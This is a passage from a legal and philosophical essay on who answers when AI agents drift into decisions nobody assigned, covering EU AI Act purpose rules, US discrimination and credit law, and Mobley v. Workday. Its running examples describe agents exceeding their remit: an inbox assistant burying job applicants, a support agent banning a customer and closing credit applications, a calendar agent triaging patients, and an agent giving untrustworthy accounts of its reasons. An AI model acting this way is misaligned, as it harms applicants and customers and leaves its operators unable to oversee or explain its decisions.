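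Appealing to roles doesn't always help, because some people have no relevant role. Andrew, whose agent removed a stranger from the waiting list for a gym class, had no role in managing the list. Roles also can't make anyone blameworthy. An editor who resigns because a reporter fabricated a story accepts the consequences without having fabricated anything. The role does create a duty to explain what happened and repair the harm, and the gap argument doesn't affect that duty.

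### One gap or several

Some philosophers deny that the problem exists. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argued that holding someone responsible covers a range of practices, such as demanding reasons, expressing disapproval and imposing sanctions, and that these are flexible enough to adapt to new technology. In his view, when there is no suitable target for blame in the full sense, there is usually one for another of these responses. He allowed that some of them might sensibly be directed at the machine, as when we correct it.

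Tigard is right that an applicant still has options when nobody can be blamed. But if we are flexible about how we hold people responsible, we can choose the wrong person. People who want someone to answer for a decision will nearly always settle on somebody, and this doesn't show that they chose fairly.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci took a middle position. They distinguished the gap in culpability, which Matthias had in mind, from three others. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain or justify to one another what happened. A gap in public accountability arises when officials and institutions can't give the public the explanation they owe it. A gap in active responsibility arises when people aren't aware of their duties to prevent future harm, or lack the ability or motivation to carry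 them out. In *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* (2025), Khomkhunsorn denied that there is a culpability gap but accepted the gaps in accountability and active responsibility.

A sceptic could object that the last of these isn't a gap, because if the provider should have tested its assistant on job applications and didn't, it is to blame in the ordinary way. This seems correct where the duty was clear. But until someone settles whether the provider or the manager's firm should do the testing, each can honestly believe it is the other's job, and the applicants have no protection.

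### Many hands

Blame can also disappear when everyone had some control and some knowledge. Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that no one's part looks large enough to blame. Slides from HPI (2026), a German computing institute, describe how this happens with AI agents and credit the idea of "responsibility evaporation" to the philosopher Luciano Floridi. In this account, everyone is responsible, "just not enough", because the user intended the goal but not the harm, the operator configured the deployment but not the specific act, and the developer built the system but not this behaviour.

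The support agent that banned the man with three faulty kettles fits this argument well. A model developer trained the model to be persistent. The provider shipped the agent with account closure enabled. Someone at the retailer typed "cut refund abuse", and her colleague noticed that complaints had risen but assumed the rise was seasonal.

However, each person's blame depends on how bad their own conduct was, not on how many other people were involved. Two burglars who carry a safe down the stairs together don't each get half the blame. Similarly, leaving account closure switched on by default may be quite bad even if three other people could have caught it. Individual blame disappears only if every lapse was trivial. In that case, it makes sense to look at the organisation that let the lapses add up, which would be the retailer here.

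Longer chains make this worse. SmarterArticles mentions a conceptual paper in the journal *Digital Society* about a "responsibility cascade", in which each further step that agents carry out leaves less moral responsibility for anyone to bear. This is plausible as a description of how people behave. Someone who approves the fourth step tends to assume that somebody checked the first three, and *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) reports a related structural failure in software pipelines that include agent-written code. The idea is more doubtful as a claim about what people deserve, because a person who assumes that somebody else checked still has a duty to check.

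*Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* (2026), a sociological account of automation in therapy, takes this argument furthest. It holds that humans and machines produce actions jointly, so responsibility arises only in the relations between them and can't belong to individual actors. This may be a good way to study a clinic, but it's not much use to a patient who waited too long, because it doesn't identify anyone she can ask for an explanation.

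### The nearest worker

Many hands can leave the applicant with nobody to blame, but blame can also fall on someone who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone" in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. In the applicant's case, the blame would fall on the receptionist.

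The best recent evidence on what this is like comes from *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), an interview study of 16 workers in the United States. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management, and each had used an AI system at work for at least three months. The interviews took place at their workplaces, lasted about an hour and a half each, and included a demonstration of the system. The researchers compared who made the decisions with who had to account for them.

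The doctors kept the final say and treated the software as an assistant. In the management group, the software's output had become the default. A recruiting director said that once the software had made a recommendation, choosing something else "feels like the decision that needs defending". The bank staff were in the worst position, because software approved or refused the loans and they had to tell the customers why. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me", one of them said. Two branch managers described bankruptcies that followed natural disasters or medical-insurance events. They thought the software had missed this context, but they had few ways to record an exception. Lee and colleagues call this mismatch "accountability-authority asymmetry".

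Sixteen interviews can't show how common the pattern is. The interviewees in each role also came mostly from one sector, so the bankers' trouble might come from banking rather than from the division of authority. And having to explain a refusal is milder than taking the blame for it. But SmarterArticles cites a similar finding from a multi-year field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology by Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić, in which employers expected workers to defend AI-generated decisions they hadn't made.

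Contracts have a similar effect. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), an analysis of terms of service, found that the documents treat an agent's behaviour as an extension of the user's intent, making users responsible for the output no matter how much the agent did on its own. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) takes almost the opposite position, proposing to calculate each party's share of responsibility from records of what the agent did. In its worked example of an agent navigating websites, the end user's share is negligible unless she had authorised the action or knew of the risk from a disclosure. The same manager could therefore bear all the responsibility under the first approach and almost none under the second. The calculation can't settle who is responsible by itself, since somebody has to choose the weights. But it is sensible to ask about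 authorisation and disclosure, and they explain why it would be unfair to blame a receptionist for an agent's triage.

The panel's organisers recommended naming a human accountable for every decision, and also governing "the system, not the agent", so that developers and deployers share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility, so the named person is likely to take the blame. With drift, nobody can name a person for a decision because nobody knows it is happening, whereas the bank staff at least knew that software was refusing the loans. A firm can name someone for the agent as a whole, but unless that person can see the agent's records and restrict what it does, the firm has only chosen in advance who will take the blame.

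### The version that survives for drift

The gap argument fails for implied decisions. The person who told the support agent to cut refund abuse could foresee that it would refuse some refunds, even if she had never heard of the man with the kettles. If she set no limits and never checked the results, she deserves some blame for what happened to him.

A narrow version of the argument holds for unprompted decisions. Suppose the provider of the clinic's calendar agent tested it on realistic bookings and saw nothing odd, and the clinic followed the instructions. In the first week, the agent starts judging urgency from patients' wording, and a woman who plays down her symptoms waits too long. Perhaps nobody did anything wrong, just as careful people sometimes have accidents with ordinary machines. But after the first complaint, or the first published report of a calendar agent doing triage, the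 provider and the clinic have something to look for. If they say in the second year that they had no idea, they are admitting that they didn't check.

Even in that first week, the clinic owes her an explanation and a prompt appointment, because seeing urgent patients first was always its job. But nobody knows that the duty has arisen. The woman thinks the clinic is busy, and the receptionist sees a full calendar, which is what she asked for. This gap is closer to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's gap in active responsibility than to Matthias's gap in blame, and it can last much longer. The provider could compare the agent's behaviour across hundreds of clinics, and the clinic could compare the calendar with its patients' notes, but until someone tells one of them to do so, each may suppose that the other is checking.

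## Intended purpose: duties that depend on what a system is declared to be for

If the calendar agent or the inbox assistant counted as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, its provider would have to assess its risks, test it, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before selling it. An organisation that used the system to help make decisions about people would have to assign competent staff to oversee it and tell those people it was being used. Almost none of these duties apply to other systems. Whether they apply depends largely on what the provider intends the system to be used for, which is awkward when an agent makes a decision that nobody intended.

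### Purpose, misuse and modification

Article 3(12) of the Act defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which that system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The evidence for this purpose is the provider's instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documents. A provider's private hope that recruiters will buy its email assistant therefore doesn't make recruitment an intended purpose, though a sales slide that shows the assistant ranking CVs might well do so.

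Article 3(13) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. "Misuse" doesn't imply bad intent here. A manager who lets an email tool handle job applications misuses it even if she never thinks about applicants. The definition fits drift rather poorly, since an agent that picks its own way of tidying an inbox is neither a human nor another system. But a regulator would probably treat the manager's setting of a vague goal as the foreseeable human behaviour.

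The duty to assess foreseeable misuse applies only to systems that are already high-risk. The European Commission says in its draft guidelines that a system "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Annex III, the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, if its intended purpose doesn't include one of them. So the maker of CV-ranking software has to consider how customers might misuse it, but the maker of an inbox assistant doesn't, even if the maker can easily foresee that job applications will arrive in the inbox.

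Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider didn't plan for in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. An inbox assistant has never had a conformity assessment to compare a change against, so it could start burying every application it receives without undergoing a substantial modification.

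The concept matters more for an agent sold for recruitment. Suppose the agent keeps notes on past hires and gradually comes to favour graduates of two universities. If the provider planned for that kind of learning and documented it in the original assessment, the change isn't substantial. If nobody planned for it, the change may be substantial, but it is unclear who made it. Nannini and colleagues treat this boundary as a compliance problem specific to agents, and conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable "behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. Their term covers any change in an agent's behaviour while it runs, not only drift into an unassigned decision. Their conclusion only helps people affected by agents that already count as high-risk.

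A firm can also change an agent by training the underlying model further. That could make the firm a provider of the model, with separate duties. Nannini and colleagues report that the European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models set the threshold for this at more than a third of the computing power used in the original training. Few firms that only want an agent to organize their email will come near that threshold.

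### The argument that there is no high-risk provider

These definitions allow an argument that resembles the one about blame, but concerns only the AI Act:

1. High-risk duties apply only to a system whose intended purpose includes a high-risk use.
2. The software firm that provides the inbox assistant excluded hiring from its purpose.
3. The manager's firm never changed that purpose.
4. The agent took up screening by itself, but an agent can't hold duties.
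5. So nobody is the provider of a high-risk system, and nobody has a provider's duties.

The inbox assistant can't be its own provider, because in law it is a product, and the Act gives duties to people and organisations. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents aren't a separate legal category and that the rules for AI systems and models apply to them, though the Commission calls its own thinking about agents "only preliminary".

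It is also fairly clear that duties depend on a system's purpose, since providers classify their systems before anyone uses them. But in *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal analysis of the Act, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say it is unsettled whether a provider's own description is enough to avoid high-risk status, or whether authorities may look at how people actually use an agent.

A footnote in the European Commission's draft guidelines gives some support to looking at actual use. Under the footnote, software that compares tenders isn't high-risk merely because it could evaluate a self-employed bidder, but its use must not result in a "de facto selection (or exclusion)" of the person instead of the proposal. Applied to the manager's inbox, this test of results would count against the assistant, because the applicants were in fact excluded. However, the footnote is only about tenders,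 and a test of results is hard to reconcile with classifying systems in advance.

Nannini and colleagues also write that an agent that screens CVs is high-risk "regardless of how its provider characterises the technology". They are right that a firm can't avoid that classification by selling a CV ranker as a "productivity companion". But their statement doesn't settle whether an agent is high-risk when its provider never meant it to screen anybody.

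Even if every premise holds, the conclusion applies only to high-risk duties. Since August 2026, transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content, whatever their purpose. If an agent interviewed European applicants by phone, as Luna did for the shop in San Francisco, its provider would have to make sure the applicants knew they were talking to an AI. The developer of the underlying model may also have duties. According to the European Commission, a model's autonomy and tool use can decide whether it is designated as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a designated model must manage that risk. However, none of these duties requires anyone to test an inbox assistant on job applications.

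### Paragraph 12

Many providers advertise their general agents for whatever an office might need, so they haven't excluded hiring. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, the European Commission would treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider's materials present it as broadly applicable and don't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly to uses that are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable" given what the system can do. The relevant materials include contracts, terms of service, usage policies, advertisements and manuals. A bare statement prohibiting high-risk uses is "insufficient" if the provider's examples or positioning promote them.

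This seems to bring foreseeability back in, although two paragraphs earlier the draft places foreseeable misuse outside the intended purpose. The two passages can be reconciled. If a provider offers an agent for any office task, using it to screen job applications isn't misuse. If the provider has clearly ruled out hiring, a manager who uses the agent for hiring anyway is misusing it, even if the provider could have predicted it.

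A provider could still challenge paragraph 12 in court. Article 3(12) refers to uses that the provider has specified in its materials, and a provider that never mentioned hiring might argue that it didn't specify that use. The obvious answer is that a sweeping claim such as "any office task" includes hiring without naming it. That answer is weaker against a provider that described a modest product and didn't list everything it wasn't for.

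Gardhouse and colleagues welcome the draft as "much-needed clarity". They read it to mean that general-purpose systems will count as high-risk unless the provider explicitly excludes high-risk uses across all its materials. Paragraph 12 is worded a little more narrowly and covers only systems that the provider presents as broadly applicable. It may not cover an assistant that can do many things but that the provider sells only for sorting email.

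The law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks paragraph 12 "effectively creates a presumption" that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, and that providers may find it hard to rebut. Many providers name human resources, recruitment, legal research or public-sector decisions in their marketing. On this view, the paragraph would make nearly every general agent high-risk. A provider would then have to prepare one product for recruitment, credit scoring, school admissions and border control, even if most customers used it for email. That is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's description of Annex III as a limited set of uses, meant to spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden.

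Providers can avoid this by excluding those uses and keeping all their materials consistent with the exclusion. A company that lists recruitment as a use on its website is trying to make money from recruiters, so it has little reason to object to meeting the rules for recruitment software. This argument is weaker for a small firm that never thought about hiring and finds that its product is high-risk because it didn't exclude that use. But the firm can still add the exclusion and revise its other materials to match.

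But this reply also strengthens the argument that nobody is the provider. The easier it is to exclude hiring, the more providers will do it, so the premise that the provider excluded hiring will be true of more agents. The exclusion helps applicants only if it changes what the agent does. Paragraph 12 requires a provider to describe its limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently", but doesn't expressly require it to build them into the software.

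In April 2026, before the draft came out, Nannini and colleagues had asked for more than documents. They suggested that the provider of a general agent platform either restrict its purpose "contractually and technically" or design it to meet the strictest duties that its foreseeable uses would bring. In their view, a provider that does neither risks acquiring high-risk duties because of something a customer does. For an applicant, the technical restriction is the useful part, since a contract clause alone doesn't stop the agent from sorting her email.

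*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how office agents respond to risky requests, gives a reason to expect technical limits from whoever builds the agent. It shares several authors with the paper by Nannini and colleagues, so the two aren't independent. *Boiling the Frog* treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular "harness", the software that determines which tools the model can call and which actions go through. For example, a model without permission to write files can't alter one. This is a good argument for putting duties on the provider, which usually builds the harness, rather than on the model developer. It is a weaker argument for choosing the provider over the deployer, because the deployer often decides what permissions to grant.

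### When a deployer changes the purpose

If the provider did exclude hiring, the manager's firm may take on the provider's duties. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it modifies the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk. The firm would then have to meet all the Act's requirements for a provider, including a conformity assessment and technical documents. The original provider would no longer count as the provider of that specific system.

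The intended purpose is by definition the provider's, so strictly speaking a deployer can't modify it. Article 25 makes sense only if a deployer can give the system a new purpose by deciding how to use it. It isn't clear how explicit that decision must be, and neither Article 25 nor the draft guidelines deal with an agent that has a vague goal and a wide choice of methods.

If the manager writes "pick the ten best applicants", she has surely changed the assistant's purpose, because she has ordered a use that Annex III lists. But if she writes "keep my inbox under control", she is asking for what the software firm sells the assistant to do. Saying that she changed its purpose in this case would mean counting every foreseeable result of an instruction as a new purpose, and foreseeable misuse would then hardly exist as a separate idea.

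Granting a tool is harder to classify. Suppose the firm connects the assistant to its recruitment database and lets it change applicants' status, but no instruction mentions hiring. Permission to mark people as rejected has almost no use outside hiring, so granting it looks like a decision to use the agent for that purpose. Access to a mailbox, by contrast, has many uses besides hiring. A sensible test would be whether the tool has a substantial use apart from the high-risk one. A court might well require more, such as evidence that somebody at the firm understood what the permission allowed.

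The firm's responsibility could also depend on what it learns later. If the manager finds the folder of buried applications in June and leaves the assistant running because it saves time, she has chosen to use it for screening. Keeping the system in service while knowing what it does seems close enough to the kind of act that "modify" suggests. This wouldn't make her firm the provider for the months before June.

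The purpose can also change in small steps, as when the manager's requests grew from flagging applicants' messages to forwarding the best ten. The last request changes the purpose, even if it felt minor to her. In Bisconti and colleagues' test scenarios, a simulated employee similarly asks for ordinary file edits and later makes a risky request. In both cases a person asked for the risky action, so there is a deployer who may have changed the purpose, but with drift there may be no such request.

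A small firm that becomes a provider by accident takes on a heavy burden and is likely to need the software firm's help. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect in July 2026, sets out what that help must include. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the software firm, as the original provider, must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

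This is fair to the software firm, which told customers not to do it, but unfortunate for the applicant, because the duties then belong to another firm that may be unable to perform them. Gardhouse and colleagues think the amendment only partly solves the problem, and note that model developers have more technical expertise while deployers know more about the setting. They also warn, with American software companies in mind, that passing risk management down to users works badly when the users lack practical control.

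The firm might also be able to get help under Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and assistance the provider needs. Nannini and colleagues think a general agent's maker could have duties as a supplier under that paragraph. It isn't obvious how this fits with the exception for makers that clearly ruled out high-risk use. Such a maker would presumably argue that the exception would be pointless if Article 25(4) imposed the same duties anyway.

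### The inbox under different documents

Paragraph 12 affects how Article 25 applies, because the more uses the provider's purpose already includes, the less there is for a deployer to change. The table shows who would be the provider of a high-risk system once the assistant starts screening, depending on the software firm's documents and the manager's instruction. The entries are based on the assumption that a court accepts paragraph 12 and that the duties have started to apply.

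| Software firm's documents | "Keep my inbox under control" | "Pick the ten best applicants" |
|---|---|---|
| Silent on hiring, assistant sold for any office task | Software firm | Software firm |
| Silent on hiring, assistant sold only for email | Probably nobody | Probably the manager's firm, with a right to help |
| Disclaimer in the terms, broad marketing | Software firm | Probably the software firm |
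| Consistent exclusion with technical limits | Nobody | The manager's firm, perhaps without a right to help |

If the software firm doesn't mention hiring, its duties depend on how broadly it describes the assistant. If it offers the assistant "for everything on your desk", hiring is part of the purpose from the first sale, and the firm should have tested the assistant on job applications before the manager bought it. If it offers the assistant only to sort and answer email, paragraph 12 may not apply, because email is a single function. But nearly every kind of business passes through email, so an authority could reasonably decide that the paragraph does apply. Nannini and colleagues list email assistants under transparency and data-protection rules and don't mark them as high-risk. That fits the narrow reading, though they wrote before the draft appeared.

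Suppose page nineteen of the terms of service forbids use in recruitment, while the home page quotes a head of human resources praising the system. This is the case that paragraph 12 most clearly covers, and the disclaimer has no effect. Without the quotation, the software firm would have a better argument, but one clause that conflicts with broad marketing is still not a consistent limit. If the manager asks for the ten best applicants, she breaks the terms. The firm will say that she also changed the system's purpose, but that is wrong if hiring was already part of it.

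In the last version, every document states that the assistant doesn't handle job applications. The software also leaves any message with a CV or a reference to a vacancy in the main inbox and tells the manager why, so the assistant isn't high-risk. If the manager gets round the limit to have the assistant pick her ten best applicants, her firm becomes the provider. Suppose instead that an applicant sends no CV and writes only that she has run a shop for six years and would like to come in for a chat. The check misses her message, and the assistant files it as low priority. In this case all four premises hold, and nobody is the provider of a high-risk system.

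That might happen to three or four applicants out of two hundred. If the software firm had written the same exclusions but built no technical limit, its legal position under paragraph 12 would apparently be the same, and the assistant could bury all two hundred. This is the strongest criticism of using declared purpose to assign duties. The approach gives providers a reason to write consistent documents, which has some value because a manager who reads them may keep the assistant away from applicants, but it gives providers much less reason to find out what their agents do with a vague goal.

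The documents don't affect whether the retailer's support agent is high-risk, since Annex III doesn't cover its shop bans. For the clinic's calendar agent, the public-services and medical-device routes to high-risk status both depend on the intended purpose, so a maker that sells it only for filling appointment slots would have much the same defence.

### When the duties begin

These duties don't bind anybody yet. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and became applicable on 27 July, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The law set 2 December 2027 as the binding start date for the Annex III duties. The rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028.

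One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Providers that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

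The European Commission extended the consultation on the draft guidelines from 23 June to 23 July 2026, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, written while the consultation was open, reported no formal timetable beyond a plan to finish before the high-risk rules take effect. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which might settle whether a vague goal or a granted permission changes a system's purpose, but those don't appear to have come out either. Until they do, a firm that connects an agent to its recruitment database can't be sure whether it has changed the agent's purpose.

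Some agents may stay outside the rules even after December 2027. The Act exempts most systems that were on the market before a cut-off date, unless their design later changes significantly. The draft guidelines still give the cut-off as 2 August 2026, but it has probably moved along with the duties. An inbox assistant bought in 2026 could remain exempt for years if its maker doesn't change it. Makers often replace the underlying model, though, and the draft also leaves open whether that counts as a significant change in design.

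## Duties that fall on whoever makes the decision, declared or not

An American employer that turns applicants away has much the same duties whether a manager reads their letters or an agent files them as low priority. The main federal statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bars employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. These duties don't depend on a tool's intended purpose. If the manager's firm were in Ohio, it would have the same duties even if the software firm had excluded hiring from the inbox assistant's intended uses and nobody had asked the assistant to screen anyone. Lenders have comparable duties when they refuse credit, and organisations have them in the EU when their decisions fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

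Under such laws, an applicant can easily tell whom to sue. But each law covers only a particular wrong, and none covers ignoring all two hundred applicants equally.

### Discrimination with and without intent

American lawyers call it disparate treatment when an employer intentionally treats someone worse because of a trait such as race or sex. Constangy's *The Big Ten*, a law firm's guide to federal plans for employment law, explains that an employer might also be liable for a neutral policy because of its unequal effect, even without intent, which is called disparate impact. The Supreme Court accepted this theory in Griggs v. Duke Power (1971). Duke Power had required a high-school diploma for jobs that people without one were already doing well, and the requirement kept out far more Black workers than white ones.

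In a disparate-impact claim, the applicant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defense succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

Drift rarely involves intentional discrimination, because nobody at the firm had any intention about the applicants. Disparate impact fits much better. The assistant answered messages that resembled ones it had answered before, and at the second stage of a disparate impact claim the firm would have to show that this resemblance has something to do with being good at the job. The firm's ignorance hurts it here, because nobody there chose the criterion or can say exactly what it was.

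The firm might reply that it had no such practice. Title VII refers to an employer that "uses" a practice, and the manager could argue, as she might under California's privacy rules, that nobody can use a screening method they have never heard of. That argument is weaker under Title VII because disparate-impact law is about the effects of how a firm actually hires, and this firm hired from among the people whose messages the assistant had left in view. Still, no court seems to have decided the point for an agent that nobody assigned to screening.

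### Who still enforces disparate impact

At present, an applicant can expect little help from the federal government. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, took its guidance on AI hiring tools off its website in January 2025, and an executive order in April directed federal agencies to deprioritise disparate-impact enforcement (Chang, *Algorithm as Agent*, 2026). According to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the order also requires the EEOC to dismiss existing litigation. In September 2025 the agency announced that it would end disparate-impact investigations, as the Democratic congressman Bobby Scott noted in a letter to its chair.

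The Justice Department went further in a June 2026 opinion. Under its proposed test, Mondaq reports, courts would presume that a selection procedure is job-related, and employers would be liable only for "irrational or arbitrary practices with no plausible job-relatedness". The assistant's preference for familiar-looking messages might fail even that test, though a firm could defend it as a preference for clear business letters.

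Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarises a reply by former agency leaders. They point out that the Supreme Court has applied Title VII's disparate-impact provisions for many years, and that the department relies heavily on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. They seem to have the better argument about current law, because disparate impact is in the text of Title VII and neither the president nor the Justice Department can repeal a statute.

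Private plaintiffs can therefore still sue. An applicant first files a charge with the EEOC, and if the agency drops it, she can go to court herself. But she loses an investigator with the power to demand documents, which is a serious loss in a case of drift, where the evidence is in the firm's logs.

Her chances also depend on which trait is at issue and where she applies. A separate federal law protects people aged 40 or over, but two federal appeals courts have held that it gives job applicants no disparate-impact claim, according to HR Dive. An older applicant in the areas those courts cover, which include Chicago and Miami, would need to rely on state law. Some states are moving in the opposite direction from the federal government. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* reports that New York and New Jersey recently made their own disparate-impact rules.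 Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

### The inbox in numbers

Suppose the manager's firm advertises a second vacancy and leaves the assistant running. Applications come from 150 men and 150 women, and the assistant answers 60 of the men (40 per cent) and 36 of the women (24 per cent).

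The usual first check is the four-fifths rule from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the rule, agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of disparate impact. Here the ratio is 24 divided by 40, or 0.6. To reach four-fifths, the assistant would have had to answer 48 women, twelve more than it did.

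The EEOC plans to rescind the parts of the Guidelines that interpret the law. National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, but that none had appeared at the time of writing. Husch Blackwell's title suggests that some older guidance has already been withdrawn. Courts have long treated the four-fifths test as a rule of thumb, so they may well keep using it after the rescission.

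The ratio doesn't take account of luck. Overall, the assistant answered 96 of 300 people, or 32 per cent. If it had picked them at random, the rates for men and women would still have differed a little. The standard error, which measures the typical size of such chance differences, is

√(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/150 + 1/150)) ≈ 0.054.

The actual difference is 0.16, about three standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, about three times in a thousand. In Hazelwood School District v. United States (1977), the Supreme Court indicated that a difference of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a doubtful explanation.

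Both calculations are worth doing because either can mislead on its own. If the assistant had answered 10 of 25 men and 6 of 25 women, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance would produce a gap of that size more than one time in five. With 10,000 men and 10,000 women and reply rates of 50 and 45 per cent, the ratio of 0.9 would look acceptable, but chance could hardly explain the difference.

The figures from the manager's firm are unlikely to be due to luck, but they don't prove that anyone meant to exclude women or show what the assistant was responding to. Perhaps more of the men mentioned shop work, and the assistant had answered messages about shop work before. That wouldn't defeat the claim, because disparate impact covers neutral criteria with unequal effects, but the firm could then argue that experience matters for the job. The comparison might also include the wrong people. If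 the job legally required a forklift licence and most of the women had none, a court would probably compare only applicants with licences.

The firm also could not defend itself by hiring equal numbers of men and women, because hiring other women would not help a woman whose message the assistant buried. Chang cites Connecticut v. Teal (1982), in which the Supreme Court held that one discriminatory step in a selection process is unlawful even if the overall result is balanced.

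### Lenders must give reasons

A lender must explain why it rejected someone, which an employer usually doesn't have to do. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It can't just say that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards. If it relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires it to name the agency that supplied the report.

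Suppose the online retailer offers its own instalment plans. Its support agent, still trying to cut refund abuse, starts closing applications from customers with many refunds. The man with the three faulty kettles applies and hears nothing. The retailer owes him reasons for the decision, even though it doesn't know the agent made one.

When he complains, the staff find a log entry showing that the agent closed his application, but no reason. They can't choose a plausible one, such as low income, because the notice must give the real reasons. Asking the agent is risky, since its answer could be as unreliable as Luna's reason for closing at weekends. The retailer can consider the application again and give honest reasons for the new decision. Reconsidering is probably the best it can do for him, but the deadline for the original notice may have passed.

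Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical mistake that occurred despite procedures reasonably designed to avoid it. The agent closed the application and refused the customer credit because he belonged to a type it had picked out, which is harder to call an electronic mistake than losing the application would be. Even if a court accepted that this was an error, the retailer would have to show that it had procedures to prevent it, which would be difficult if it let the agent close applications without recording why.

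### Mobley v. Workday

Parties other than the employer or lender can also have a duty. In the United States, Mobley v. Workday is the main test of whether a supplier of hiring software can also be liable. As Chang recounts, Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs through the software company Workday's platform. Every employer rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

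Title VII's definition of an employer includes "any agent" of one. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' legal agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. She described its software as "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over forty, that alone wouldn't make the spreadsheet's maker a legal agent. Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination and, according to KMK Law's *Outsourcing Hiring Won't Outsource Risk*, also rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, since it didn't procure workers for employers.

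In May 2025 she let applicants aged 40 or over join a nationwide group, called a collective, to pursue the age claim. That ruling was preliminary, and Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar". In March 2026 she refused to dismiss the age claim. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, thinks that order changed little. In June she let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The law firm Duane Morris says this ruling didn't decide the merits either. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

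Most recently, in two filings on 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse to certify several wider classes (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that for most members there is no evidence its AI features ever scored them. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data didn't include it. The hearing on both requests is due on 9 March 2027.

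Workday also argues that applicants report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features as from nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the software wasn't the cause, because most job applications fail and both sets of employers would be expected to reject many applicants. The useful comparison is between the success rates of older and younger applicants within each set, and the parties need the applicants' ages to make it.

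### Whether the theory works without delegation

Chang defends the judge's theory and proposes a boundary based on who has the power to decide. Under this test, a vendor whose software rejects applicants before any human sees them is the employer's legal agent. If the software only recommends, the vendor's status depends on whether recruiters assess the recommendations or nearly always follow them. A company that only publishes a model for anyone to download isn't the legal agent of an employer that runs it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher.

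It is easier to show who decided in the inbox assistant's case than in Workday's. Workday can say that recruiters made the decisions, but no recruiter looked at the applications the inbox assistant buried. It is harder to show that anyone delegated hiring to the assistant. An employer that signs a contract for screening software and uploads its vacancies has obviously handed over part of its hiring, whereas the manager only handed over her email.

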